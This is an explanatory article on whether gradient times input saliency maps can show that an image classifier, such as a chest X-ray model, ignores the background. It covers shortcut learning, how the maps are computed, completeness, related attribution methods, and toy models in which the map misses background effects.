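# Gradient times input maps as evidence that an image classifier ignores the background

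## What does it mean for an image classifier to ignore the background?

Gradient times input scores each pixel of an image by its supposed importance to a neural network's output. It multiplies the pixel's value by a measure of how sensitive the output is to that pixel, and the resulting scores form a picture. Researchers use such pictures to argue that a network recognises an object by the object itself and ignores the background. For example, if the bright pixels all fall on a cow, they argue that the network has learned to recognise cows and not meadows.

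Networks sometimes rely on the background. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes networks that appear to classify cows well until the cow stands somewhere other than grass. Grass is a *shortcut* here, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions of use. An ordinary test will not reveal the shortcut, because developers usually split one collection of images at random into training and test sets, so the grass is in both. The paper shows this with a toy network that sorts stars from moons. In training, stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing once the shapes moved.

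### Images, logits and derivatives

A computer stores an image as an array of numbers. A greyscale X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 50,176 numbers, one brightness value per pixel. A colour image of that size has three times as many. A classifier is a function f that takes the array, x, and returns a score for each class it can recognise. These scores are called *logits* and are converted into probabilities in a final step. If an image can belong to only one class, the classifier predicts the class with the highest logit. X-ray classifiers often test for several findings at once, in which case each finding has its own logit and threshold.

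The *derivative* of a logit with respect to a pixel measures how fast the logit changes as that pixel alone changes. If the derivative is 3, brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.03. If the derivative is negative, brightening the pixel lowers the logit. These estimates are good for small changes but may be poor for large ones, because a network's logit is a highly curved function of the pixels. For the same reason, the derivative can differ from one image to the next. The derivatives of one logit with respect to every pixel, taken at one image, make up the *input gradient*.

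A *saliency map* is a picture that scores each pixel of an image by its supposed importance to a model's output, and the score of a pixel or region is its *attribution*. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* divides the methods into those that alter parts of the image and record how the output changes, and those that use derivatives, such as gradient times input.

Defining the background also requires a *mask*, a labelled outline that divides the image into foreground (the object) and background (the rest). In *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2022) write the mask as an array with 1 in the region of interest and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the image by the mask leaves the foreground, F, and multiplying it by the mask with the 1s and 0s swapped leaves the background, B. Since F and B together make up the image,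 f(x) can also be written f(F, B).

The choice of mask is not always obvious. For COVID-19 X-rays, Bassi and colleagues treat the lungs as the foreground. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (Dack and Dai, 2025) also includes the heart and the aorta. A classifier that relies on the heart therefore uses the background by the first definition and the foreground by the second.

### Chest X-rays from several hospitals

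Medical imaging shows why the claim is worth checking. Developers often pool X-rays from several hospitals to get enough data, and the hospitals differ in how their images look and in what share of their patients are ill. A network that can tell the hospitals apart can then use that difference to predict illness without detecting signs of disease.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital but in only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. The team scored its networks by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A network trained on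 Mount Sinai and NIH images together scored 0.931 on new images from the same pool and 0.815 on Indiana images. Simply ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without examining any of them, scores 0.861 on the pool. When the network was tested on each hospital separately, where knowing the hospital is no help, it scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on NIH images.

Another experiment showed that the effect depends on the imbalance itself. Zech and colleagues drew training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network scored 0.739 on pooled data from the two hospitals and 0.732 on data from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the pooled score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score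 fell to 0.641.

An X-ray image can show which hospital it came from, partly through its corners, where technicians place a metal token that marks left and right. In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) tested whether a network could identify an image's source from its outer part alone. They took four public X-ray collections, one of which supplied the COVID-19 cases for most published classifiers at the time. They scaled each image so that its shorter side measured 360 pixels, covered the centre with a black square of 300 by 300 pixels, and trained a network to identify the collection from what remained. The AUC was at least 0.92 for every pair of collections and close to 1 for most. Because the network might have been using the images' proportions, they also ran the test with a somewhat smaller square on images cropped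 to similar shapes and with the contrast evened out, and the lowest AUC was still 0.92.

Bassi and colleagues cite this experiment as proof of background bias in mixed datasets and describe it as removing all lung regions. Maguolo and Nanni say only that the square hides most of the lungs, so a little lung tissue may have helped the network. One of the collections also consists of children's X-rays, which makes it easy to pick out for reasons unrelated to tokens or scanners. More importantly, a network that sees only the borders has to use them, so its success proves that the borders contain useful information but doesn't show whether a classifier that sees the whole X-ray uses it.

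The same information is also in the lungs. Dack and Dai erased everything except the lungs, the heart and adjoining vessels, and a network still identified which of four large collections an image came from with about 99% accuracy, against 25% for guessing. Some of that accuracy may come from the outline of the erased area, since thin line drawings of the anatomy alone gave about 89%, but most of it seems to come from brightness and texture. A classifier could thus ignore everything outside the lungs and still sort patients by hospital, so evidence that it ignores the background is not evidence that it avoids shortcuts.

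### Three readings of the claim

"The classifier ignores the background" can express at least three claims of very different strength. Let B′ be another background that replaces B.

The *prediction claim* concerns one image and one stated replacement. It holds if f(F, B′) gives the same predicted class as f(F, B). A stricter version requires the logits to change by less than a stated amount. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, ran a check of this kind by swapping the left-right markers between a COVID-19-positive and a COVID-19-negative X-ray. Inserting the marker style more common among positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the opposite swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect, so the disturbance from cutting and pasting does not explain the result.

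The replacement background has to be specified because a prediction may stay the same with one replacement and change with another. Black is also a replacement background, and the training images may not have included any like it. If painting the background black changes the output, the cause may be the loss of the old background or the unfamiliarity of the new one.

The *accuracy claim* is that f(Fᵢ, B′ᵢ), where B′ᵢ is a new background for image i, gives the correct label for the same, or nearly the same, share of a test set as f(Fᵢ, Bᵢ). This can be true even if the background affects many predictions, because gains and losses can cancel. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 images correctly, and new backgrounds turn ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right. Accuracy is still 80%, although the new backgrounds changed a fifth of the predictions.

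Testing a classifier at a new hospital changes the patients along with the backgrounds, so F does not stay fixed and the test does not directly check the accuracy claim. The labels can shift too. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) trained a network on a Spanish collection and saw its AUC fall from 0.944 on that collection to 0.646 on images from Stanford. They also report that radiologists often disagreed with the labels in two of the public collections, including Stanford's. We therefore cannot tell from the drop alone how much of it the background caused. A good score at a new hospital is also ambiguous, because DeGrave and colleagues found that some shortcuts, such as the patient's position in the frame, carry over from one collection to another.

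The *independence claim* is that background pixels have no influence on the logits: f(F, B) = f(F, B′) for every foreground F and every pair of backgrounds B and B′. This implies the prediction claim and the accuracy claim for any replacement. The reverse does not hold, because no finite number of successful replacements rules out a background that would change the output.

Almost no ordinary classifier can meet this standard if it is taken literally. A network that receives the whole image needs the surrounding pixels to work out where the object is. Developers can come close with a pipeline that Bassi and colleagues describe as standard practice. One network outlines the lungs, the pipeline erases everything outside the outline, and a second network classifies what remains. The second network never receives the background pixels, but the pipeline as a whole can still respond to them because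 they may affect where the first network draws the outline.

People who write that a model "focuses on the lungs" rarely say which of these claims they mean. A hospital that wants to know whether a scanner upgrade will break its classifier needs something like the accuracy claim, while a doctor who wonders whether a marker in the corner of the image produced today's result needs the prediction claim.

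### One unchanged image

All three claims compare f(F, B) with f(F, B′), and each limits *background reliance*, the change in a model's output or accuracy when the background changes and the foreground stays the same. Measuring background reliance requires at least two versions of an image, but a gradient times input map is computed without B′, from the pixel values of the original image and the derivatives of the logit at that image.

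A derivative near zero over the background does mean that very small changes there would barely move the logit. But replacing grass with sand changes thousands of pixels at once, each by a large amount, and the derivative at the original image need not predict the effect of such a change. Going from the map to any of the three claims therefore takes a further inference.

Whether that inference is sound depends partly on *faithfulness*, the degree to which attributions match what the model uses. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) contrasts faithfulness with *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. The paper is about language models, but its terms apply equally to images. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, a map that highlights the lungs would look plausible to a radiologist even if the network had based its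 answer on the corner token.

Looking harder at the map does not show whether it is right, because there is no known correct answer for what a trained network used in an ordinary photograph. *Saliency Maps* gives the example of a photograph of a dog beside a book, which a network labelled "greyhound". A map built from the plain input gradient highlighted the dog and some areas around the book. Grad-CAM, a coarser method that works from a late layer of the network, highlighted only the book. Trusting the gradient map because it highlighted the dog would mean assuming that the network used the dog, which is what the map is supposed to help establish.

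A saliency map can concentrate on the relevant part of an image even when the classifier's prediction is wrong. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) measured how strongly maps concentrated on the chest in X-rays from three sites. For its convolutional network, Grad-CAM attribution was typically about 1.6 times as dense on the chest as it would be if spread evenly, for both correct and incorrect findings. Adding this measure to the model's own confidence improved error detection negligibly at best. The study did not include gradient times input, and its errors do not prove that the network used the background, because a network can also go wrong by misreading the lungs.

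The main question is therefore whether, and when, a gradient times input map computed at (F, B) can support a conclusion about (F, B′).

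## How is a gradient times input map computed, and what do its values mean?

Computing a gradient times input map takes one image, one trained network and a choice of class:

1. Run the image x through the network and store every intermediate value (the *forward pass*).
2. Choose one logit, f.
3. Work back from that logit to the image to find the derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ for each pixel value xᵢ (the *backward pass*).
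4. Multiply each derivative by its pixel value, which gives the attribution aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.
5. If the image is in colour, combine the red, green and blue attributions of each pixel into one number.
6. Scale the numbers to a range of greys or colours and draw them.

A network with two pixels and one unit is enough to show steps 1 to 4. A unit multiplies its inputs by learned *weights*, adds a learned constant called a *bias*, and passes the result through a simple function, often the *ReLU*, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Let the unit compute h = ReLU(3x₁ + x₂ − 1), and let the logit be 2h. If x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3, the forward pass gives h = 0.8 and a logit of 1.6.

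The backward pass multiplies the slopes between the logit and each pixel. A ReLU has slope 1 when its input is positive and slope 0 when it is negative, so the derivatives in this example are 2 × 1 × 3 = 6 for x₁ and 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 for x₂. Multiplying each pixel's value by its derivative gives attributions of 0.5 × 6 = 3 and 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. In a real network, many paths lead from a pixel to the logit, and the backward pass adds up the products along all of them. It does this for every pixel at once, so a map takes little more compute than a prediction.

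### Choices that change the picture

Some researchers differentiate a class's probability instead of its logit. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) preferred logits because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of the other classes fall. But a map of one logit can miss part of the reason for a prediction. Suppose grass lowers the camel logit and doesn't change the cow logit. A map of the cow logit then gives the grass no attribution, even if the network would have predicted "camel" without it.

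The opposite error is also possible. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) point out in *Not Just A Black Box* that a feature that adds the same amount to every logit doesn't affect the probabilities. Such a feature still receives attribution in a map of any single logit. Mapping the difference between two logits, such as cow minus camel, avoids both errors for that pair of classes.

Step 4 can often use either of two sets of pixel values, because developers commonly subtract the average training brightness from an image before it enters the network. If the average is 0.45, a pixel with brightness 0.50 enters as 0.05. The derivative is the same for both values, so multiplying by the original brightness gives an attribution ten times as large. Using the original values also makes black pixels blank in the map, while using the shifted values makes pixels of average brightness blank instead.

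For colour images, Shrikumar and colleagues added each pixel's three attributions with their signs. *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this sum with the rule Simonyan and colleagues used for the plain input gradient, which keeps only the largest absolute value of the three. If a pixel's attributions are +2, −3 and +1, the signed sum is 0 and the pixel disappears from the map. The largest absolute value is 3, and the sum of the absolute values is 6.

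The way a map is displayed also determines whether readers can see the signs of the attributions. Some maps use one colour for positive attributions and another for negative ones, while others show only absolute values. Shrikumar and colleagues displayed only the positive attributions, which hides any background that counts against the class.

Scaling can change a map's appearance most of all. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) reports that a few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest, which can leave a map almost entirely black, and recommends capping the values at the 99th percentile. Suppose a greyscale image has 50,176 pixels, of which 100 object pixels have an attribution of 1, 40,000 background pixels have 0.01, and the rest have 0. Without a cap, the background appears at 1% of full brightness, so the map seems to show only the object. The cap lowers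 the maximum to 0.01, so all 40,000 background pixels appear as bright as the object. The underlying attributions are the same in both maps, totalling 400 for the background and 100 for the object.

### Foreground share

Adding up attributions before any scaling avoids this problem. The *foreground share* is the absolute attribution inside the mask divided by the absolute attribution in the whole image:

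foreground share = Σ |aᵢ| over the foreground ÷ Σ |aᵢ| over all pixels

In the example above it is 100/500, or 20%, however the map is drawn.

A smaller example with signed values is the linear classifier f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 4x₃ + 3x₄ + 0.5, where the first two pixels show the object.

| Pixel | Region | Value | Derivative | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | foreground | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |
| x₂ | foreground | 0.6 | −1 | −0.6 |
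| x₃ | background | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| x₄ | background | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 |

The absolute attributions sum to 2.4 in the foreground and 3.5 overall, so the foreground share is 69%. Keeping the signs would give 1.2/2.3, or 52%. Using the derivatives without multiplying by the pixel values would give 3/10, or 30%. If a paper reports only that "69% of the attribution lies on the object", readers can't tell which of these calculations it used. The share also depends on how much of the frame the object fills, so it needs a correction for area.

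The logit for this image is 2.8. Changing both background pixels to 0.9 would raise it by 5.2, to 8.0. The map assigns only 1.1 to the background because it multiplies each gradient by the pixel's current value, and the background pixels are dark.

### Where the method came from

The input gradient is the older part of the method. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed explaining a single decision by the derivatives of the class probability with respect to the input features. In an application to drug discovery, they explained a model's predictions about which compounds were toxic. They noted that the explanation is zero wherever the probability is flat.

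Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to deep image classifiers. Near a given image, a network's logit is roughly a linear function of the pixels, with the derivatives as weights. The team expected the pixels with the largest derivatives to lie on the object, and used them to locate objects in a public contest. With five guesses allowed per image, their method failed on 46.4% of the images. The winning method failed on 29.9%, but it was trained for localisation and theirs was not. Input gradients therefore carry information about where objects are. But the contest scored only whether a method located the object, not whether the network used the object to classify the image, so the result is weak evidence that a network ignores the background.

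Shrikumar and colleagues introduced multiplying the gradient by the image as a comparison for their own method, DeepLIFT. They described the product as an estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. In a linear approximation, setting pixel i to zero lowers the logit by about xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

Their first argument for multiplying was that the maps looked better, and advocates have cited the sharper look since. Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph itself, because a black and white edge in the image can produce an edge in the map even if the gradient has none there. In *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016) saw something similar in a small network trained on handwritten digits. The plain gradient placed much of its attribution outside the digit, while a method equivalent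 to gradient times input placed almost none there. They explained the crispness partly by the background pixels being zero, and it faded when they added noise to the images.

A second reason in the literature is *gradient saturation*, where a feature matters but the output has levelled off, so its derivative is zero. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, write that the product can address this. It can't when the derivative is exactly zero, because the product is then zero too. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so at x = 2 the product is 2 × 0 = 0, although the input accounts for the whole output. Shrikumar and colleagues treated such cases as a reason to prefer DeepLIFT.

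The best justification for multiplying the gradient by the input is that the product measures how much each input contributes to the present output, whereas the gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a change in that input. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with two investments whose total value in ten years is 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. An extra dollar adds $1.05 to that total if put into the first investment and $10 if put into the second. But if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 to the total and the second only $10,000. A claim about what happens when the background changes is closer to a claim about sensitivity than about contribution, so the product is an odd choice of evidence for it.

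### What the products add up to

For a linear classifier, f(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b, the derivative of the logit with respect to each pixel is that pixel's weight, so gradient times input is wᵢxᵢ, which is exactly what the pixel adds to the logit. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (Grabska-Barwińska, 2020) shows this for a linear classifier with no bias term, trained on handwritten digits. In an image of a 3, nearly all the digit's pixels add to the logit for "3". In an image of a 6, most of the digit's pixels subtract from the logit for "1".

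For a linear classifier, the map also measures one form of reliance on the background. Painting the background black lowers the logit by the sum of the background attributions, whatever the foreground contains. The map may not be enough to predict the effect of a different background, because that requires the weights. Dividing a pixel's attribution by its value gives its weight, but only if the value isn't zero.

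Part of this carries over to ReLU networks without biases. If every pixel value is multiplied by a positive number a, every unit's input is multiplied by a as well. A ReLU passes that factor on unchanged, as do the pooling layers that take the average or maximum of neighbouring values. The whole network therefore satisfies f(ax) = a f(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to a, and then setting a = 1, gives

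Σ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ = f(x)

so the attributions add up to the logit. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, state this result and extend it to networks with biases. *Completeness* is the usual name for the property that the attributions of all pixels add up to the logit, or to its difference from the logit of a reference image.

Most networks do have biases, and then a second sum appears:

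f(x) = Σ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σ bₖ · ∂f/∂bₖ

The second sum is a remainder that gradient times input does not assign to any pixel. In the two-pixel network above, the attributions of 3 and 0.6 add up to 3.6, but the logit is 1.6, so the remainder is −2. A foreground share leaves out this remainder because it is a fraction of the total that the map distributes among the pixels, and that total can be far from the logit.

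*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) arranges the same split as a matrix with one row per class, one column per pixel value and a last column for the biases, so that each row sums exactly to that class's logit. Armenta does not claim that the entries are good explanations, and entries can sum exactly to a logit without being faithful.

The remainder can be large. Many modern networks use *batch normalization*, which shifts and rescales the values inside the network using averages stored during training. These shifts act as biases, and Srinivas and Fleuret found that they are often much larger than the ordinary biases. Grabska-Barwińska tested ResNet-50, which uses batch normalization, on a photograph of a gazelle. The gazelle logit was 18.3, but the products summed to very different values, often negative, at the pixels and at successive layers. In a version retrained without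 biases, the sum at every layer equalled the new logit of 20.2.

The remainder also depends on the image, since a bias counts only if its unit is active. If the two pixels in the small example were darker and the unit switched off, the remainder would go from −2 to 0. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that a model using only the bias term correctly classified more than 30% of test images in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A constant term would give every image the same class and be right about 1% of the time, so the bias term must contain information about the image. Background pixels can affect the logit through that term, by switching units on or off, without receiving any attribution for that effect.

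The biases can be removed, but this doesn't improve every kind of map. Deleting them outright ruined the accuracy of most of the modern classifiers that Grabska-Barwińska surveyed, but reducing them gradually and retraining restored more than 99% of ResNet-50's performance. She then tested the maps by removing pixels until the predicted class changed. By this test, the signed maps became more accurate, while maps of absolute values hardly improved. She concluded that explanations don't need completeness to be useful.

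Completeness isn't sufficient either, because it fixes the total of the attributions but not how that total is divided among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the example of min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two inputs. For positive inputs, a ReLU network without biases can compute it as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, the output is 1, and gradient times input gives 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. If x₁ is the object and x₂ the background, the attributions are complete and the foreground share is 100%, even though painting the background black, which sets x₂ to 0, would change the output from 1 to 0.

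Ancona and colleagues turn this into a general test, *Sensitivity-n*. A method passes if, for every set of n pixels, the attributions in the set add up to the change in the output when those pixels are set to zero. Completeness is the case where the set is the whole image. They prove that gradient times input and the related methods they study pass for every n only if the network behaves linearly. A claim about the background needs the sum to match when the set is the background, which isn't guaranteed for a nonlinear network. In their experiments on Inception V3, a large photograph classifier, the gradient-based methods often got even the sign of an attribution wrong.

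### Integrated gradients, LRP, DeepLIFT and SmoothGrad

Several other methods are closely related to gradient times input, and some maps published under other names are identical to it. Two of these methods compare the image with an explicit *baseline*, x′, a reference image that represents absent input and is often all black.

*Integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, averages the derivatives along a straight line from the baseline to the image:

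aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Integrated gradients attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), with or without biases. Software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, prove that one calculation is enough for ReLU networks without biases if the baseline is zero. In these networks, scaling an image up or down doesn't change the derivatives, so their average equals the derivative at the original image, and integrated gradients becomes gradient times input. Integrated gradients therefore gives the same misleading answer for min(x₁, x₂).

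For a linear model, the derivative is wᵢ everywhere along the line, so the integral is wᵢ and integrated gradients with a zero baseline is exactly wᵢxᵢ. Adebayo and colleagues mistakenly give the integral as wᵢ/2 because they integrate αwᵢ instead of wᵢ. Their version would make the attributions add up to only half the change in the logit. A constant factor doesn't change how a map looks, so their point about its appearance still holds.

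*Layer-wise relevance propagation*, or LRP, starts with the logit and passes it down through the network, giving each unit a share in proportion to what it contributed. In the version called ε-LRP, unit j receives

rⱼ = Σₖ hⱼwⱼₖ / (zₖ + ε · sign(zₖ)) · rₖ

where hⱼ is the unit's output, wⱼₖ is its weight into unit k of the layer above, zₖ is that unit's total input including its bias, and rₖ is the amount it has to pass down. The small number ε prevents division by zero. If ε is negligible and all units are ReLUs, an active unit's output equals zₖ, so the divisions cancel from layer to layer and leave gradient times input. Shrikumar and colleagues and Kindermans and colleagues both proved this, and it holds for networks with biases.

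The equivalence with ε-LRP fails for some other units, such as sigmoids, and when ε is large. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues explain in *Robust Explainability* (2021) that a larger ε absorbs weak or contradictory contributions and leaves a sparser map. The difference can matter for backgrounds. *Training with Explanations Alone* (2024) reports that penalising background attributions during training made classifiers more resistant to background bias with ε-LRP than with gradient times input.

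*DeepLIFT* also works backwards from the logit, but it compares each unit's input z with the input z′ that the unit receives when the network is given the baseline. In the basic version, the attribution is

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · mᵢ

where mᵢ is the result of a backward pass that replaces each unit's slope by (σ(z) − σ(z′))/(z − z′), and σ is the unit's function, such as a ReLU. As *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) explains, this lets the method assign importance even where the gradient is zero. Nielsen and colleagues describe DeepLIFT as equivalent to gradient times input, but the proof by Ancona and colleagues requires ReLU units, no biases and a zero baseline. Under those conditions, and with a negligible ε, all three methods coincide with gradient times input.

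The two-pixel network has a bias, so the four methods do not all give the same values. ε-LRP with a negligible ε gives 3 and 0.6, the same as gradient times input. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both give about 1.33 and 0.27, which add up to the logit of 1.6. All four methods give the first pixel 83% of the total, but only because the network has a single unit. With several units, the biases can change the proportions as well as the total.

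*SmoothGrad* is a way of averaging any of these maps. It adds random noise g to the image n times, computes a map M for each noisy copy, and takes the mean:

M̂(x) = (1/n) · Σ M(x + gₖ)

Smilkov and colleagues proposed SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, after finding that a pixel's derivatives could fluctuate sharply between images that looked identical and that the network classified the same way. They got good results with noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range and saw little change beyond 50 copies. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses similar settings. For gradient times input, software can average the products from each copy or multiply the original image by the averaged gradient, and the two generally give different maps. Every noisy copy shows the same scene, so averaging makes the map less dependent on one exact set of pixel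 values but doesn't test a different background.

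## How can the map be blank over a background that decides the prediction?

A pixel's gradient times input attribution is zero if the pixel's value is zero or the logit's derivative with respect to that pixel is zero. The background can still affect the prediction in either case, because a different background changes the pixel values and often the derivatives too. The map also covers only one logit, and the background may affect another.

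The examples below show how this happens in models with two input pixels. F is the brightness of the foreground pixel and B that of the background pixel, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Every map has a foreground share of 100%, but changing the background changes the logit or the predicted class.

### Dark pixels

Suppose a bright object and a dark background both raise the logit:

f = 3F + 5(1 − B)

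A white object on a black background (F = 1, B = 0) has a logit of 8. The derivatives are 3 and −5, so the attributions are 3 × 1 = 3 and −5 × 0 = 0. All of the attribution lies on the object, but replacing the black background with a white one lowers the logit from 8 to 3.

The foreground share also depends on how the software stores pixels. Suppose it stores each pixel as its brightness minus 1, so that black is −1 and white is 0. To give the same outputs as before, the classifier must compute 3F − 5B + 3 from the stored values. The logit is still 8 and the derivatives are still 3 and −5, but the attributions are now 3 × 0 = 0 and −5 × −1 = 5. The foreground share drops from 100% to 0% for the same photograph and, in effect, the same classifier. Subtracting 0.5 instead of 1 gives a share of 38%, and other numbers between 0 and 1 can give any share between 0% and 100%.

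Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, made this comparison with a network trained to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The network had three layers of 1,024 ReLU units each. They then made a copy for the same digits with pixel values from −1 to 0. In the copy they changed only the first layer's biases, by exactly enough to cancel the shift, just as the constant in the two-pixel model changed from 5 to 3. Both networks gave the same output for every digit, and both were 98.3% accurate.

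The two networks had identical input gradients, but their gradient times input maps differed. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, the black background is 0 and can never receive attribution. When they run from −1 to 0, the background can receive attribution, but the pure white parts of the digit can't because they are now 0. Averaging over noisy copies with SmoothGrad didn't remove the difference. The only evidence is a set of heatmaps, which show that the maps change but don't measure how much the foreground's share of the attribution changes.

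A network can even depend entirely on pixels that the multiplication erases. Brocki and Chung (2020), in *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps*, placed black boxes on 2,000 of 4,000 photographs, chosen at random, and trained a small network to tell which photographs had a box. The network was right on 99.8% of test images. They mapped it with Rectified Gradients, a method that discards weak signals during the backward pass and then multiplies the result by the image. Every pixel inside the boxes scored zero. When they left out the multiplication, the boxes appeared in the map. Gradient times input ends with the same multiplication, so it must also give those pixels zero.

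Shifting the pixel values doesn't solve the problem, because some colour is always stored as zero. Brocki and Chung also tested ResNet-50, a large photograph classifier, with pixel values from −0.5 to 0.5. Middle grey is zero on that scale, and the maps suppressed the grey plumage of owls. A background of the same grey would disappear too.

Mapping the input gradient without the multiplication avoids this problem, since the map then shows the derivative of −5. It doesn't help with saturation, gating or a background that acts on another class, because the derivative itself is zero in those cases.

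### Saturation

A bright background can also receive no attribution if its effect has levelled off. In

f = 2F + 4 · min(1, 2B)

the background's contribution grows until B reaches 0.5 and then stays at 4. At F = 1 and B = 0.8, the logit is 6, of which the background supplies 4. But the derivative with respect to B is zero, so the attributions are 2 and 0. A black background would lower the logit to 2.

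The blank map correctly shows that small changes to the background don't affect the logit, which stays at 6 for any background brightness between 0.5 and 1. The prediction therefore stays the same for many replacement backgrounds, but may change for a black one.

Large networks do level off in this way. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, faded photographs in from black and recorded the output of Inception V4, another photograph classifier, for the correct class. The output rose early, then flattened, and was barely changing at full brightness. They faded the whole image at once, so the experiment doesn't show how often a background saturates by itself.

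### Gating

In the third model, the background supplies no evidence for the class but decides whether the evidence from the object counts:

f = min(F, 10B)

A network might work like this if it responded to a cow's shape only when the picture contained some grass. At F = 1 and B = 0.8, the logit is min(1, 8) = 1. The object term is the smaller one, so the derivatives with respect to F and B are 1 and 0, and the attributions are also 1 and 0. If the background turns black, the logit falls to 0.

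This is a version of the min(x₁, x₂) example from Sundararajan and colleagues. Completeness holds, and integrated gradients with a black baseline gives the same map, because F and 10B grow in proportion as the image fades in from black, so F stays the smaller of the two.

One could defend the map by saying that F limits the output, since slightly brightening the object would raise the logit and slightly brightening the background would not. Sundararajan and colleagues compare their result with an older method from economics, *Shapley-Shubik*, which adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages each input's effect. For the gating model, adding only the object or only the background to a black image does nothing. Whichever is added second gets the full credit of 1, so each averages one half and the foreground share is 50%. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice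 between the two results somewhat subjective.

The choice of attribution method matters more when the claim is that a classifier ignores the background. Both pixels are necessary for the output, and only the Shapley-Shubik attribution reflects this. Unlike gradient times input and integrated gradients from black, it evaluates the network on the object with the background removed.

Some interactions leave the background visible in the map. If the logit were the product F × B, gradient times input would give the two pixels equal attributions at any brightness. The background disappears in the gating model because B is far above the level where it starts to matter. *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) makes the related claim that integrated gradients can fail when pixels interact by multiplication and their individual gradients are small.

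SmoothGrad helps only if some noisy copies cross the point where the derivative changes. With noise of 20% of the pixel range, about 7% of copies dim the background below 0.5 in the saturation model. Multiplying the original image by the averaged gradient then gives a foreground share of about 82% instead of 100%. In the gating model, only about one copy in 4,000 crosses the threshold, so almost always none of the usual 50 copies will cross it.

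### A background that acts on another class

Like the grass that lowered the camel logit, a background can decide the prediction by acting on a rival class. Suppose a classifier chooses between "bird" and "bat", and a dark background counts in favour of "bat":

bird = 2F
bat = 3 − 4B

At F = 1 and B = 0.8, the logits are 2 and −0.2, so the classifier predicts "bird" with a probability of 90%. The map of the "bird" logit has attributions of 2 for F and 0 for B. If the background turns black, the "bird" logit and its map stay the same, but the "bat" logit rises to 3, so the classifier predicts "bat" and the probability of "bird" falls to 27%.

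The map of the "bird" logit is correct, since that logit does not depend on the background. No other method of attributing the same logit would show the background's effect on the prediction. A map of the difference between the logits, 2F + 4B − 3, does show it. Its attributions are 2 for the object and 3.2 for the background, which gives a foreground share of 38%.

Bassi and colleagues ran into this problem when designing the ISNet, a classifier trained with a penalty on background attribution in LRP maps. Suppose a background feature is correlated with class C in the training data, and the penalty applies only to the map for class C. The network can then learn to use the feature to lower the logits of all the other classes. It still predicts class C because of the background, but the map for class C shows no background attribution. The feature appears only as negative attribution in the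 other classes' maps. Bassi and colleagues therefore compute a map for every class and penalise both positive and negative background attribution.

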